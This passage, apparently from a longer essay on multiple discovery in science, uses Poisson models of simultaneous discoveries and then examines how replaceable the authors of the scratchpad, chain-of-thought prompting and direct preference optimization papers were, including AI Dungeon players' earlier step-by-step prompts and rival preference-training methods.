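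The 24 years between Yule and Fermi are not a reliable estimate of how long science would have waited without Yule, because someone might have found the process sooner if Yule's paper had not already satisfied the people who knew of it. The table also includes only results that were rediscovered, so it can't show how many never were. Still, it is some evidence that people can keep rediscovering an idea for decades, which a count limited to the first few months would miss.

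### Ideas with different rates

The constant-rate model has another testable consequence. If arrivals are random and nothing stops them, the number of discoverers per idea over a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared this distribution with Merton's list of multiples in 1963. Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples attract several hands and others none:

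| Independent discoverers | Price's model, per 1,000 ideas | Merton's 264 multiples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| 1 | 368 | – |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

A Poisson distribution closely matches the counts of discoveries with two, three or four discoverers. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, summarises a 1978 study which found that the distribution predicts almost all the variation in Merton's counts and in Ogburn and Thomas's.

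Unlike Merton, Simonton concluded that multiples do not prove discoveries are inevitable, because a model that fits the multiples also predicts that many discoverable ideas are never found, more than a third of the total in Price's version. Luck would produce multiples when many people make many attempts. In 1979 Simonton compared chance, the spirit of the times and individual genius as explanations for multiples, using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. Chance received the most support, followed by the spirit of the times.

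The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of multiples leaves out ideas found by one person or by nobody. The estimate depends mainly on the ratio of triples to doubles, which in a Poisson distribution is one third of the average number of discoverers per idea. Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles give an average of about 0.85, which implies that about 43 percent of ideas are never found. But Simonton suspected that historians had missed many multiples, particularly those with few discoverers. If they had missed half of the doubles and none of the triples, the average would fall to 0.43 and the share never found would rise to 65 percent. Because the estimate depends so heavily on how many multiples historians missed, it is not much use for deciding whether a particular idea would have waited.

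Price's model also fails in the bottom row, where it predicts four cases and Merton's list has 17. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, argue that this pattern is general. They compared Poisson curves with Merton's cases, 1,434 multiples collected by Simonton, and 880 from the Protein Data Bank. In each dataset, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than a Poisson distribution predicts.

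They found the same long tail in a set of multiple discoveries that they identified from citations. They looked for influential papers that had displaced an older one, meaning that later authors cited the new paper without the old. They counted two papers as a multiple discovery if both had displaced the same predecessor. By this test, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing made a multiple discovery in the 1930s, since both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

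Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that discoveries are still inevitable. Inevitability doesn't follow from their data, because two papers can displace the same predecessor decades apart, and the later researchers may have read the earlier paper. One of their examples pairs Watson and Crick's paper on DNA with Franklin and Gosling's, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results before they published. Li and colleagues' case against the Poisson distribution is stronger, because it also rests on three collections that don't use their citation measure.

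One would expect a long tail if some ideas attract far more teams than others, as Hill and Stein found for proteins. Such differences affect the estimated delay more than they might appear to. Suppose the average idea has a 3 percent chance of rediscovery each year, but a tenth of ideas have a 21 percent chance and the rest only 1 percent. After twenty years, 74 percent of the ideas would still not have been rediscovered, compared with 54 percent if all had the same 3 percent chance. About 70 percent of the twins in any one year would come from the popular tenth.

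Someone who studied only simultaneous discoveries would therefore see mostly ideas with an average wait of about four years. Nine in ten of all ideas would have an average wait of about a century, but hardly any of them would appear in the sample. So even a perfect estimate for known simultaneous discoveries wouldn't apply to ideas in general. For the same reason, the field's average is a poor guide to how long an idea would have waited when many groups were visibly pursuing it.

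### Common triggers

Rates also change over time. Clancy points out that an idea may become easier to find as researchers fill in the knowledge around it, or harder as they move on to other questions. In deep learning the change is often sudden, commonly because a shared event, such as the release of a model, puts an idea within reach of many groups at once. λ is close to zero for everybody before the event and may be very high for a few months afterwards.

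When a common trigger prompts several groups to work on the same idea, their papers cluster, and the gap between them has a different meaning. Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January, and two groups each take between four and six months to find and write up the same useful trick. If every finishing date in that range is equally likely, their papers will appear 20 days apart on average. The first group is replaceable, since without it the field would have had the trick about 20 days later. But the 20 days depend only on how similar the two groups' schedules were. In the constant-rate model, such a short gap would suggest that a third and a fourth team were close behind. With a common trigger, the two groups may have been the only ones working on the idea, and without both of them it could have waited for years.

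A long wait followed by two discoveries close together is one sign of a common trigger. Suppose an idea seems to have been within reach for a decade before two groups published it 59 days apart. If the rate had been one discovery every ten years throughout, the chance of a second discovery within 59 days of the first would have been 1.6 percent. More likely, something had recently made the idea easier to find, or the second group had heard about the first group's work.

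A trigger also changes whose absence would have mattered. If dozens of groups could have found the trick once the model was available, none of them was hard to replace, and the date of the discovery depended mostly on the people who built and released the model. How long the model would have been delayed without them is a separate question, and that delay could be much longer.

A trigger reaches only the groups with access to it. If only the developer's staff and a few partners can use a new model, the rate for everyone else stays at zero, and two papers from people with access are very weak evidence of how soon an outsider would have had the idea.

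## Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

The 59-day gap in the estimates above is between two papers from Google. On 30 November 2021, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Show Your Work* that language models do much better on multi-step calculations if they first write their working on a "scratchpad". On 28 January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported a similar effect for word problems in plain English in *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The two groups were probably not independent, and other people had found the idea before either of them, so the pair is a weaker example of simultaneous discovery than it first appears.

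### Adding 29 and 57

Most language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers and produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the next token has to be the answer, the model must compute it in a single pass through those layers, however hard the question is. Nye and colleagues think this is partly why models that could write a correct program often couldn't predict its output.

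They kept the network the same and changed the task. Ordinarily, a model asked to add 29 and 57 must produce 86 straight away. With a scratchpad, it first writes out the steps children learn at school. It adds 9 and 7, writes down the 6 and carries the 1. Then it adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8, and finally gives the answer, 86.

Each token of working gives the model another pass through its layers, so a longer problem gets more computation. The working also serves as memory, because everything the model writes becomes part of its input. It can look back at a carried 1 instead of keeping track of it internally. Nye and colleagues also expected small errors to build up less, because the model has to commit to a definite digit at each step, and they found the working useful for seeing where a model had gone wrong.

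Most of their experiments used fine-tuning. For addition, they trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns) on 100,000 problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Models trained with a scratchpad learned to add once they were above a certain size, but models trained on the answers alone didn't, even at the largest size tested. On numbers of nine and ten digits, longer than any in training, the answer-only models failed completely, while the scratchpad models improved steadily with size.

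The worked steps may have helped simply by giving the models more to learn from. Nye and colleagues tested this by training a model with scratchpads and then training it further to answer directly. The model gained no significant benefit from having seen the steps. The improvement therefore seems to depend on writing the steps while solving the problem.

They also tried few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples. For this they used a model with 137 billion parameters. The results for polynomials (working out, say, −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at *x* = 1) and for short, artificially generated programs were:

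| Task | Method | Answer only | With scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials | Four examples in the prompt | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials | Fine-tuning (a smaller model) | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Generated programs | Three examples in the prompt | 11% | 26.5% |
| Generated programs | Fine-tuning | 20% | 41.5% |

The 26.5 percent depends on a changed scoring rule. The prompted model kept giving the final value the wrong variable name, so it would have scored roughly zero under the original rule.

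Programs written by people were harder. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned the large model on only 374 programming tasks, it predicted the output correctly for 5.1 percent of the test tasks with the scratchpad, compared with 10.3 percent when it answered directly. Accuracy with the scratchpad rose to 17.3 percent after they added about 17,000 programs that the model itself had generated, and to 26.6 percent with two more large collections of code. In late 2021, then, the scratchpad was promising, but it needed a lot of training data to help on realistic programs.

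### Eight worked examples

Wei and colleagues used examples written in ordinary sentences instead of the training and the formal notation. They wrote eight arithmetic questions, each with an answer that gave a few sentences of reasoning before the result. In one, Shawn has five toys and gets two more from each parent. The answer explains that this makes four more toys, and that five plus four is nine. They put the new question after these examples, and the model continued in the same style.

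One test question was how many hours a week John spends looking after ten dogs that each need half an hour a day. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model replied 50. When they included reasoning, the model worked out that ten dogs take five hours a day, multiplied by seven and got 35.

The largest model again had 137 billion parameters. The new prompt raised its score from 7.6 to 45.0 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 6.3 to 14.8 percent on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems that OpenAI had released three months earlier. The GSM8K score rose to 19.5 percent when a calculator program redid the sums in the model's working. This was slightly above the 18 percent that OpenAI's researchers had obtained by fine-tuning a larger model on 500 examples and also using a calculator.

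To find out why the prompt worked, Wei and colleagues changed what the model wrote and when it wrote it:

| What the model wrote | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 7.6% | 6.3% |
| An equation, then the answer | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| A row of dots, then the answer | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| The answer, then the reasoning | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| The reasoning, then the answer | 45.0% | 14.8% |

The dots gave the model extra tokens, and therefore extra computation, without any content. Since they made no difference, more computation can't be the whole explanation. But nobody had trained the model to use dots, so computation may still matter. The result suggests that a model like this one can use the extra computation only if it writes down meaningful partial results. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either, which counts against the idea that the examples merely helped the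 model recall relevant knowledge.

The gains on these two sets of problems appeared only in models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. In *NN Inner Monologue*, a web page about these prompts, the writer Gwern Branwen offers a simple explanation for why size matters so much. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. On a five-step problem, a model that is 99 percent reliable at each step succeeds 95 percent of the time, and one that is 90 percent reliable succeeds 59 percent of the time. A model that is 60 percent reliable succeeds only 8 percent of the time, so writing out the steps helps it little.

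### Were the two groups independent?

Merton's term "multiple" applies only if the two groups worked independently, and most of the evidence suggests that they didn't. All of Wei's co-authors were at Google Brain, and so were most of Nye's. Nye, an MIT student, did most of the work while visiting Google. Maarten Bosma co-wrote both papers, so at least one member of the chain-of-thought group knew about scratchpads before the public did.

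The two papers also share a predecessor, an August 2021 paper in which Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google reported that large models were much better at writing programs than at predicting what programs would output. Nye and colleagues set out to solve this problem. At least six of the scratchpad paper's twelve authors, including Nye and Bosma, had worked on the August paper, as had Quoc Le, who later co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper.

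The models also appear to be closely related. Nye and colleagues used those from the August paper, which had up to 137 billion parameters and were trained on web documents and dialogue. Wei and colleagues used models of the same type and maximum size, trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. Neither group states that the models were the same, but they probably came from related projects.

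Wei and colleagues cite the scratchpad paper as one of the two works closest to their own. They had therefore read it by the time they published, but the citation doesn't show when they had the idea. Their experiments may have been well under way in November. Two groups in the same company can also learn about each other's work months before either writes it up, and there is seldom a public record of such conversations. Without dated internal records, we can't tell whether chain-of-thought prompting grew out of the scratchpad or was developed in parallel by people who knew about it. Either way, the 59 days don't measure how long an independent group would have taken.

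Wei and colleagues claim to be the first to show, by prompting alone, that large off-the-shelf models can reason. This is true only on a fairly narrow reading, because Nye and colleagues had already prompted an unmodified model with four polynomials and their worked solutions, the same procedure applied to a more formal task.

The chain-of-thought paper mainly added breadth. Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples on six sets of arithmetic problems. With other examples, they applied the method to common-sense questions and to small puzzles, such as whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it. Sets of examples written by three different people all worked. They also tested rival explanations and found the model size at which the gains began. Their method was also much easier to copy than a fine-tuned scratchpad.

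### A closer match at OpenAI

The other work Wei and colleagues single out is a better candidate for independent discovery. In October 2021, about a month before the scratchpad paper, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to write out the steps of word problems and used a separate model, a verifier, to check the solutions. Nye and colleagues do not cite them. The two groups worked for rival companies and started from different problems, so quite likely neither had heard of the other's project.

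If the two groups worked independently, models that write out intermediate steps would have appeared at almost the same time even if one group had not done the work. But Cobbe and colleagues concentrated on the verifier and on GSM8K, the set of problems they released with the paper. They might get little credit for the written steps under Patinkin's test of whether a discovery was part of a work's central message.

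GSM8K also matters because its solutions already spelled out the reasoning in words. When Wei and colleagues replaced their own eight examples with short ones drawn at random from GSM8K's training set, the prompt worked about as well. The usual way to test a large model on a new benchmark without training it is to paste a few of the benchmark's own examples into the prompt. Someone who did this with GSM8K and kept the solutions intact would have been using chain-of-thought prompting, perhaps without thinking of it as a method.

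This is a better reason than the 59-day gap to think that Wei and colleagues were replaceable. By the end of 2021, several organisations had models of about the right size, the examples were public, and large models did badly on the benchmark. Someone would probably have tried the obvious prompt within the following year. But they might not have run the dots test or tried coin flips, and without those, readers could have mistaken a good score on GSM8K for a result only about arithmetic.

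### The players of AI Dungeon

Researchers had made networks write out steps well before 2021. In 2017, Wang Ling and colleagues trained a network on algebra problems with written explanations, so that it wrote an explanation before giving its answer. In the spring of 2020, Vered Shwartz and colleagues introduced "self-talk", in which a language model chooses an answer to a question about an everyday situation by first asking itself related questions and answering them. Ling's method needed special training, and self-talk dealt with a different kind of problem. The closest early match to chain-of-thought prompting came from people playing a game.

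In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Few people had direct access to the model. But AI Dungeon, an online adventure game in which a language model writes the story, offered its paying players a version called Dragon that ran on GPT-3. One player said it cost about $5 a month.

GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic when asked for an answer outright. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, early users of the game and of OpenAI's own service discovered in July 2020 that they could work around this by setting up a conversation with a fictional character and having the character solve the sum one step at a time. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and Branwen described it on a page about the model.

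In an April 2026 article called "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'", *Atlantic* staff writer Alex Reisner credits users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, with the invention.

*You Can Probably Amplify GPT3 Directly*, a forum post by Zachary Robertson, shows what the trick looked like in practice. To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, Robertson used two separate sessions of the game, one to take the first number off the list and one to keep a running total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the total went from 9 to 12, then 16, then 21, the correct sum. He described the idea as unoriginal and his implementation as the first he knew of.

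GPT-3 needed a lot of help from Robertson to get that far. Earlier in the session, it had added 0 and 4 and got 5. When he tried to teach it to carry, it began carrying when there was nothing to carry, and added 115 and 23 to get 1,241. Robertson wrote that he had almost given up several times while looking for the right prompts. Two readers tried to get similar results from the game and couldn't. Another suspected that people would mostly share the sessions in which the human had quietly done much of the work.

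Other users were trying similar things. One invented a notation for checking whether a string of digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and GPT-3 almost got it right by working through the digits in pairs. Another user's attempt drew on the players' discovery, since it was inspired by an AI Dungeon example in which the characters discussed mathematics in simple language. *GPT3* (Robertson, 2020), a set of slides that ends with a session of the game, lists "chaining" as a prompting technique and explains that it means breaking questions up, so the idea already had a name of sorts, though a different one lasted.

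In February 2021, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published a version of the idea in a research paper. Among other techniques, they recommended prompts that make a model break a problem down before answering. Wei and colleagues cite this paper twice, but only to support the point that results vary with the wording of a prompt. They don't mention it among the earlier work on step-by-step reasoning.

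### Copying or rediscovery

Reisner and Branwen agree that the gamers came first but disagree about whether later researchers copied them. Reisner describes an industry copying the gamers' trick, while Branwen writes that several groups rediscovered it and gives scratchpads and chain of thought as examples. The disagreement matters for replaceability. If the later researchers were copying, their papers might have come much later without the gamers. If they found the idea independently, their papers would have appeared on the same dates even if the gamers hadn't found it in July 2020.

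Rediscovery is the more likely explanation for the scratchpad. Nye and colleagues present their method as an answer to the August 2021 finding about program outputs, and connect it with research since 2014 on teaching neural networks to execute algorithms. Some of that research sought ways to let a network use more computation on harder problems. A group with this background had good reason to try writing out the steps, whether or not its members had heard of AI Dungeon.

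The evidence about chain-of-thought prompting is weaker. Like Nye and colleagues, Wei and colleagues don't mention the players when they discuss related work. But researchers rarely cite message boards, and they can absorb an idea without remembering where it came from, as Wallis may have done with his numbered tables. The citation of Reynolds and McDonell shows that the idea could have reached Google from the GPT-3 enthusiasts, but doesn't prove that it did.

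The players' discovery is also evidence of how quickly people find such ideas. GPT-3 was the common trigger. Smaller models couldn't follow the steps reliably, so hardly anyone could have found that the trick worked before 2020. Once GPT-3 was available, players and early users found it in about two months. This is a single observation, but it fits Robertson's remark that the idea was not original.

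Gamers were ahead of the laboratories partly because a game gave many people cheap access to a model that most academic researchers couldn't use, and they spent hours talking to it. They were also used to steering it through characters and dialogue, which happened to be a natural way to get it to write out its reasoning.

### First use, publication and adoption

The delay between the players' discovery of chain of thought and its publication depends on what we count as publication. People were using step-by-step prompts with GPT-3 by July 2020, and in a loose sense they published the idea then, since Robertson's post and Branwen's page were public. The first research paper to recommend something similar came seven months later. Nye and colleagues published measurements after 16 months, and Wei and colleagues after 18.

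The idea was public between 2020 and 2022, but readers lacked a reason to believe that it worked in general. A table in which MultiArith scores rise from 7.6 to 45.0 percent is harder to dismiss than a forum post with one correct sum, several wrong ones and readers who couldn't repeat the result.

Researchers quickly adopted chain-of-thought prompting after January 2022. In April, Google announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that it had tested with chain-of-thought prompts. In May, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that a large model would often reason step by step without any worked examples if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Because their paper builds on that of Wei and colleagues, it can't help us estimate how soon someone else would have found chain-of-thought prompting. It does show how little was needed once people knew what to look for. By 2023, according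 to Branwen, it was standard to train models on text that contained step-by-step reasoning.

In their November 2021 paper, Nye and colleagues suggested letting a model learn to use its scratchpad by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, with a reward for correct answers. Developers did not release the first prominent models trained in roughly this way until 2024. Written reasoning has since become central to the most capable AI systems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), one of OpenAI's reasoning models solved a famous open mathematical problem in a single attempt in May 2026.

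### Did the delay slow AI down?

Soon after the release of ChatGPT, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, used this history to argue that keeping quiet about capabilities can slow AI progress. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until early 2021, disagreed. They were arguing about whether AI would have advanced faster if discoveries had come into general use sooner, which is a separate question from the counterfactual delay.

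Conjecture said that the idea had stayed within a small circle around AI Dungeon for a few years, and that this had greatly slowed progress. Once it was public, many groups began to fine-tune their models on written reasoning, which made the models more capable and more useful for the companies' own research. More impressive models then attracted customers and investment. Because investment compounds, an earlier start would have had larger effects later.

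Christiano doubted almost every part of this. He didn't believe the idea came from AI Dungeon, because he thought it was what people try when they want a model to do math, and he said people inside the labs had discussed it many times. He thought it became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it, around the time of PaLM, and that the delay had almost no effect on the pace of AI. Any effect, he argued, must have come through investment. He also questioned whether fine-tuning on reasoning had produced large gains, saying that ChatGPT and the leading programming models of the time didn't depend on it. Conjecture pointed to PaLM and replied that outsiders didn't know how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

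"A few years" was an exaggeration, since 18 months passed between the players' discovery and the chain-of-thought paper. Christiano's question about the gains has a much stronger answer now that reasoning models have become so important, but this doesn't mean that the 18 months mattered. Nye and colleagues published their suggestion about reinforcement learning nearly three years before the reasoning models of 2024. Something other than ignorance of the idea must have held developers back for most of that time, perhaps the quality of the models or the difficulty of the training.

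Researchers can test Christiano's claim about timing by giving old models the new prompts. Wei and colleagues did a version of this when they tried their examples on GPT-3 and got results comparable to those of Google's model. If that version of GPT-3 was essentially the one from 2020, the model had the ability for 18 months before most people knew about it. *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, a note on the researcher Andy Matuschak's website, puts the gap at 19 months and draws the worrying conclusion that developers may not be able to tell what a model can do before they release it.

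But researchers can measure an ability that is still too weak to be useful. A model that scores 15 percent on GSM8K gets about six out of seven problems wrong. Christiano claimed that models had to become good enough to use the technique productively, and GPT-3's results are compatible with that. A better test would measure how much step-by-step prompts improved the performance of models from each half-year between 2020 and 2022 on work that people would have paid for. A large improvement in 2020 would strengthen Conjecture's case, but if the improvement was negligible until PaLM, the delay can't have made much difference.

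Dated records from the laboratories would be even more useful. Christiano was at OpenAI when GPT-3 came out, so he was in a position to know what people there talked about, but he gave no names or dates. Messages and test results from 2020 and 2021 would show whether researchers were routinely asking models for intermediate steps and whether anyone had measured how much this helped. Quite possibly, many people had discussed the idea but nobody had checked how well it worked. If so, a convincing paper in the autumn of 2020 could have changed what the laboratories did next.

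On the public evidence, Christiano's view seems closer to the truth, at least for the large laboratories. OpenAI was training models on worked solutions by October 2021, before either Google paper appeared, and Google used chain of thought with PaLM within about ten weeks of publishing it. Neither company seems to have depended on news from a message board. An effect through investment is harder to rule out. That would require knowing whether investors in 2021 would have spent more on AI if they had seen GPT-3 solve word problems, and the surge of money after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes any smaller response to chain of thought very hard to detect.

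## Direct preference optimization and its many relatives

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), posted in May, gave a formula for training a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. An exact formula is easier to compare between groups than an idea like chain-of-thought prompting, which is hard to date. Four other groups posted methods with a similar aim in April and May, and dozens of variants followed. The four groups' work helps show how replaceable Rafailov and colleagues were, but the variants show much less because their authors had read the original.

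### Training on preferences

Suppose a model has written two summaries of the same forum post, and a person has marked one as better. Researchers can collect tens of thousands of such choices, because people often find it easier to compare two summaries than to write a good one. They then train the model to write more summaries like the preferred ones.

In early 2023 the usual method for training language models on human preferences was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues had shown to work with deep learning in 2017. It starts from a language model fine-tuned on good answers, called the reference model. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts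 the language model to get higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to the reference model, because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on.

Training with PPO takes a lot of memory and time. It usually needs four networks: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. The model being trained also has to keep generating new answers throughout training.

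To turn choices into scores, researchers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Call the preferred answer y⁺, the rejected answer y⁻ and the prompt x. If the two answers have rewards r(x, y⁺) and r(x, y⁻), the probability that a person prefers y⁺ is

σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50 percent. A difference of 0.5 gives about 62 percent, and a difference of 2 about 88 percent.

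### Deriving the formula

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on preference data without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by asking what model RLHF would produce if it worked perfectly.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for the reference model. For each prompt, RLHF tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

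(average of r(x, y) over the model's answers) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the model gives. The number β sets the size of the penalty.

The best possible model has an exact formula. Define

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity that RLHF maximises is equal to β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π_opt are identical. So π_opt is the best model.

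The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards differ by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the best model gives the higher-reward answer e^5, or about 148, times as often as the other.

The formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by solving for the reward:

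r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and the term cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can calculate. Rafailov and colleagues then put the model in training in the place of π_opt and chose the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible, so that people's actual choices become as probable as possible:

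loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × [log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))]

Suppose β = 0.1 and, relative to the reference model, training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3. The two log-ratios differ by 5, so the margin m is 0.5 and the loss for this pair is −log 0.622, or about 0.474. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.693.

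Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the step is proportional to σ(−m), so it shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. For this pair, σ(−m) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. If the model had ranked the pair wrongly by the same margin, it would be 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can make a model produce degenerate text.

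"Direct Preference Optimization" also proved that ignoring Z(x) loses nothing, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best model. But DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if the Bradley–Terry formula describes people's choices correctly and training finds the exact optimum. With limited data, the two methods can produce different models.

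In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO did at least as well as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO at its best setting. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the win rates were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's forum summaries to PPO's in 58 percent of comparisons. The comparison on dialogue was weaker because they could not get a publicly available PPO model to do better than Pythia-2.8B, the base model from which they had trained their own, so they used a different method as a rough stand-in for PPO.

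### The parts were old

Most of this derivation existed before 2023. The Bradley–Terry formula dates from 1952, and Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for the best model to earlier papers, the oldest from 2007. Researchers were using the RLHF objective on language models by 2020. The new step was to solve for the reward and notice that Z(x) cancels, which takes a few lines of algebra. Somebody could have written it down at least three years earlier.

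DPO may therefore be a small example of what Zuckerman and Lederberg called a postmature discovery. But almost certainly fewer people were looking for such a method in 2020 than in 2023, so it does not follow that the field could easily have waited another three years.

According to the paper's contribution statement, Archit Sharma started a discussion of weighted regression, an older family of methods that uses the formula for the best model, as an alternative to PPO. Rafael Rafailov proposed, in conversations with Eric Mitchell, that a language model could itself serve as a reward model, and later derived the formula. Mitchell wrote the first implementation. So the discovery needed people who knew both the reinforcement-learning literature and PPO's practical problems, and their number was growing fast in early 2023.

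### Two rivals from text summarization

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba and Tsinghua University posted *RRHF*, the earliest of the alternatives, in April 2023. Their method collects several answers to each prompt, which can come from the model itself, ChatGPT or people, and ranks them by quality. It scores each answer by the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to it. Whenever a worse answer scores higher than a better one, the method adds the difference to the loss. A second loss term trains the model to reproduce the best answer.

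RRHF and DPO both use a language model's own probabilities as scores and avoid reinforcement learning. But RRHF's loss has no reference model, and no derivation connects it to the goal of RLHF. Yuan and colleagues also used a separate reward model to rank the answers in most of their experiments. In that form, RRHF performed about as well as PPO. Human judges preferred RRHF in 27 comparisons and PPO in 25, and called 48 a tie.

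It did worse in the setting closest to DPO's, where it learned only from the pairs of answers in an existing dataset. This training slightly lowered the starting model Alpaca's score on an automatic scorer, from −1.18 to −1.31. When the model also learned from its own ranked answers, it scored −1.03, the same as with PPO.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, came closer. They worked at Google and posted their paper in May, the same month as DPO. Their loss for a pair of answers is

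max(0, δ − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x))

plus a term that keeps the model close to good example answers. The loss is zero once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by δ, which was 1 in their experiments. One version, which they called "direct", trains on the human choices without any reward model.

SLiC-HF differs from DPO mainly in that it compares the two answers' probabilities rather than how much those probabilities have changed. In the worked pair above, suppose the preferred answer is long and its log-probability has risen from −62 to −60, while the rejected answer is short and its log-probability has fallen from −37 to −40. DPO gives this pair a margin of 0.5 in the right direction, but SLiC-HF gives it a loss of 21 because the long answer is still far less likely than the short one.

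Zhao and colleagues tested the direct version on summaries of forum posts. A ranking model rated the trained model's summaries above human-written ones 83 percent of the time, up from 45 percent. A version that ranked the model's own summaries reached 86 percent. But the direct version's summaries kept getting longer during training, and they used the ranking model to decide which stage of training to keep. Human judges compared a model with 770 million parameters, trained on its own ranked summaries, with an older PPO model with 6 billion, and preferred the smaller model's summaries 66 percent of the time.

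Both groups drew on research into summarization. Yuan and colleagues credit BRIO, a 2022 method that teaches a model to rank possible summaries. Zhao and colleagues adapted SLiC, an earlier method of their own that did not involve RLHF, and say BRIO has a similar purpose. They do not cite RRHF. The two groups probably worked independently, since they were at different companies and each had its own reasons to try a ranking loss.

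### The closest twin

Researchers also train robots and simulated characters from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and chooses the better one. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, found a way to train on these choices without a reward model, and their method includes DPO as a special case.

Hejna and Sadigh started from the Q-function, a standard tool in reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation. Subtracting the discounted value of the next situation from this total gives the reward for the action itself. They substituted this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and trained the Q-function directly on people's choices.

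A language model answering one prompt is a simple case of the same problem. The prompt is the situation and the whole answer is the action. Nothing comes afterwards, so the value of the next situation drops out and the Q-function equals the reward. Hejna and Sadigh show in an appendix that, in this case, the version of their method that uses the same KL penalty as RLHF has exactly the same formula as DPO.

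This is a much closer match than any between scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting. But Hejna and Sadigh mention DPO in the appendix of a November 2023 version of their paper, so they may have noticed the connection only after reading about DPO. They tested their method on simulated robots and walking figures, where it matched or beat their own reward-model baseline on six of eight tasks. They left language models to future work.

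Both groups were also at Stanford. Joey Hejna had already written a paper with Stefano Ermon, who co-supervised the DPO project, and the appendix uses the algorithm from that paper to recover DPO. By October 2023, Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh had written another paper with Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, who were both in the DPO group. Hejna and Sadigh call DPO concurrent work, and there is no reason to doubt that they developed their method separately. But the two groups shared a collaborator and much of their background, and may well have heard about each other's projects.

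### More distant relatives in robotics

Kang, Shi and colleagues, at Zhejiang and Westlake universities in China, posted their method in *Beyond Reward*, also in May 2023. They train one network to summarise a recorded sequence of actions as a list of numbers, and another to act as a given list describes. They then search for the list that best matches the sequences people preferred. Like DPO, this avoids a separate reward function, but it uses neither the formula for the best model nor a comparison with a reference model. It is hard to see how a reader would have got from it to DPO.

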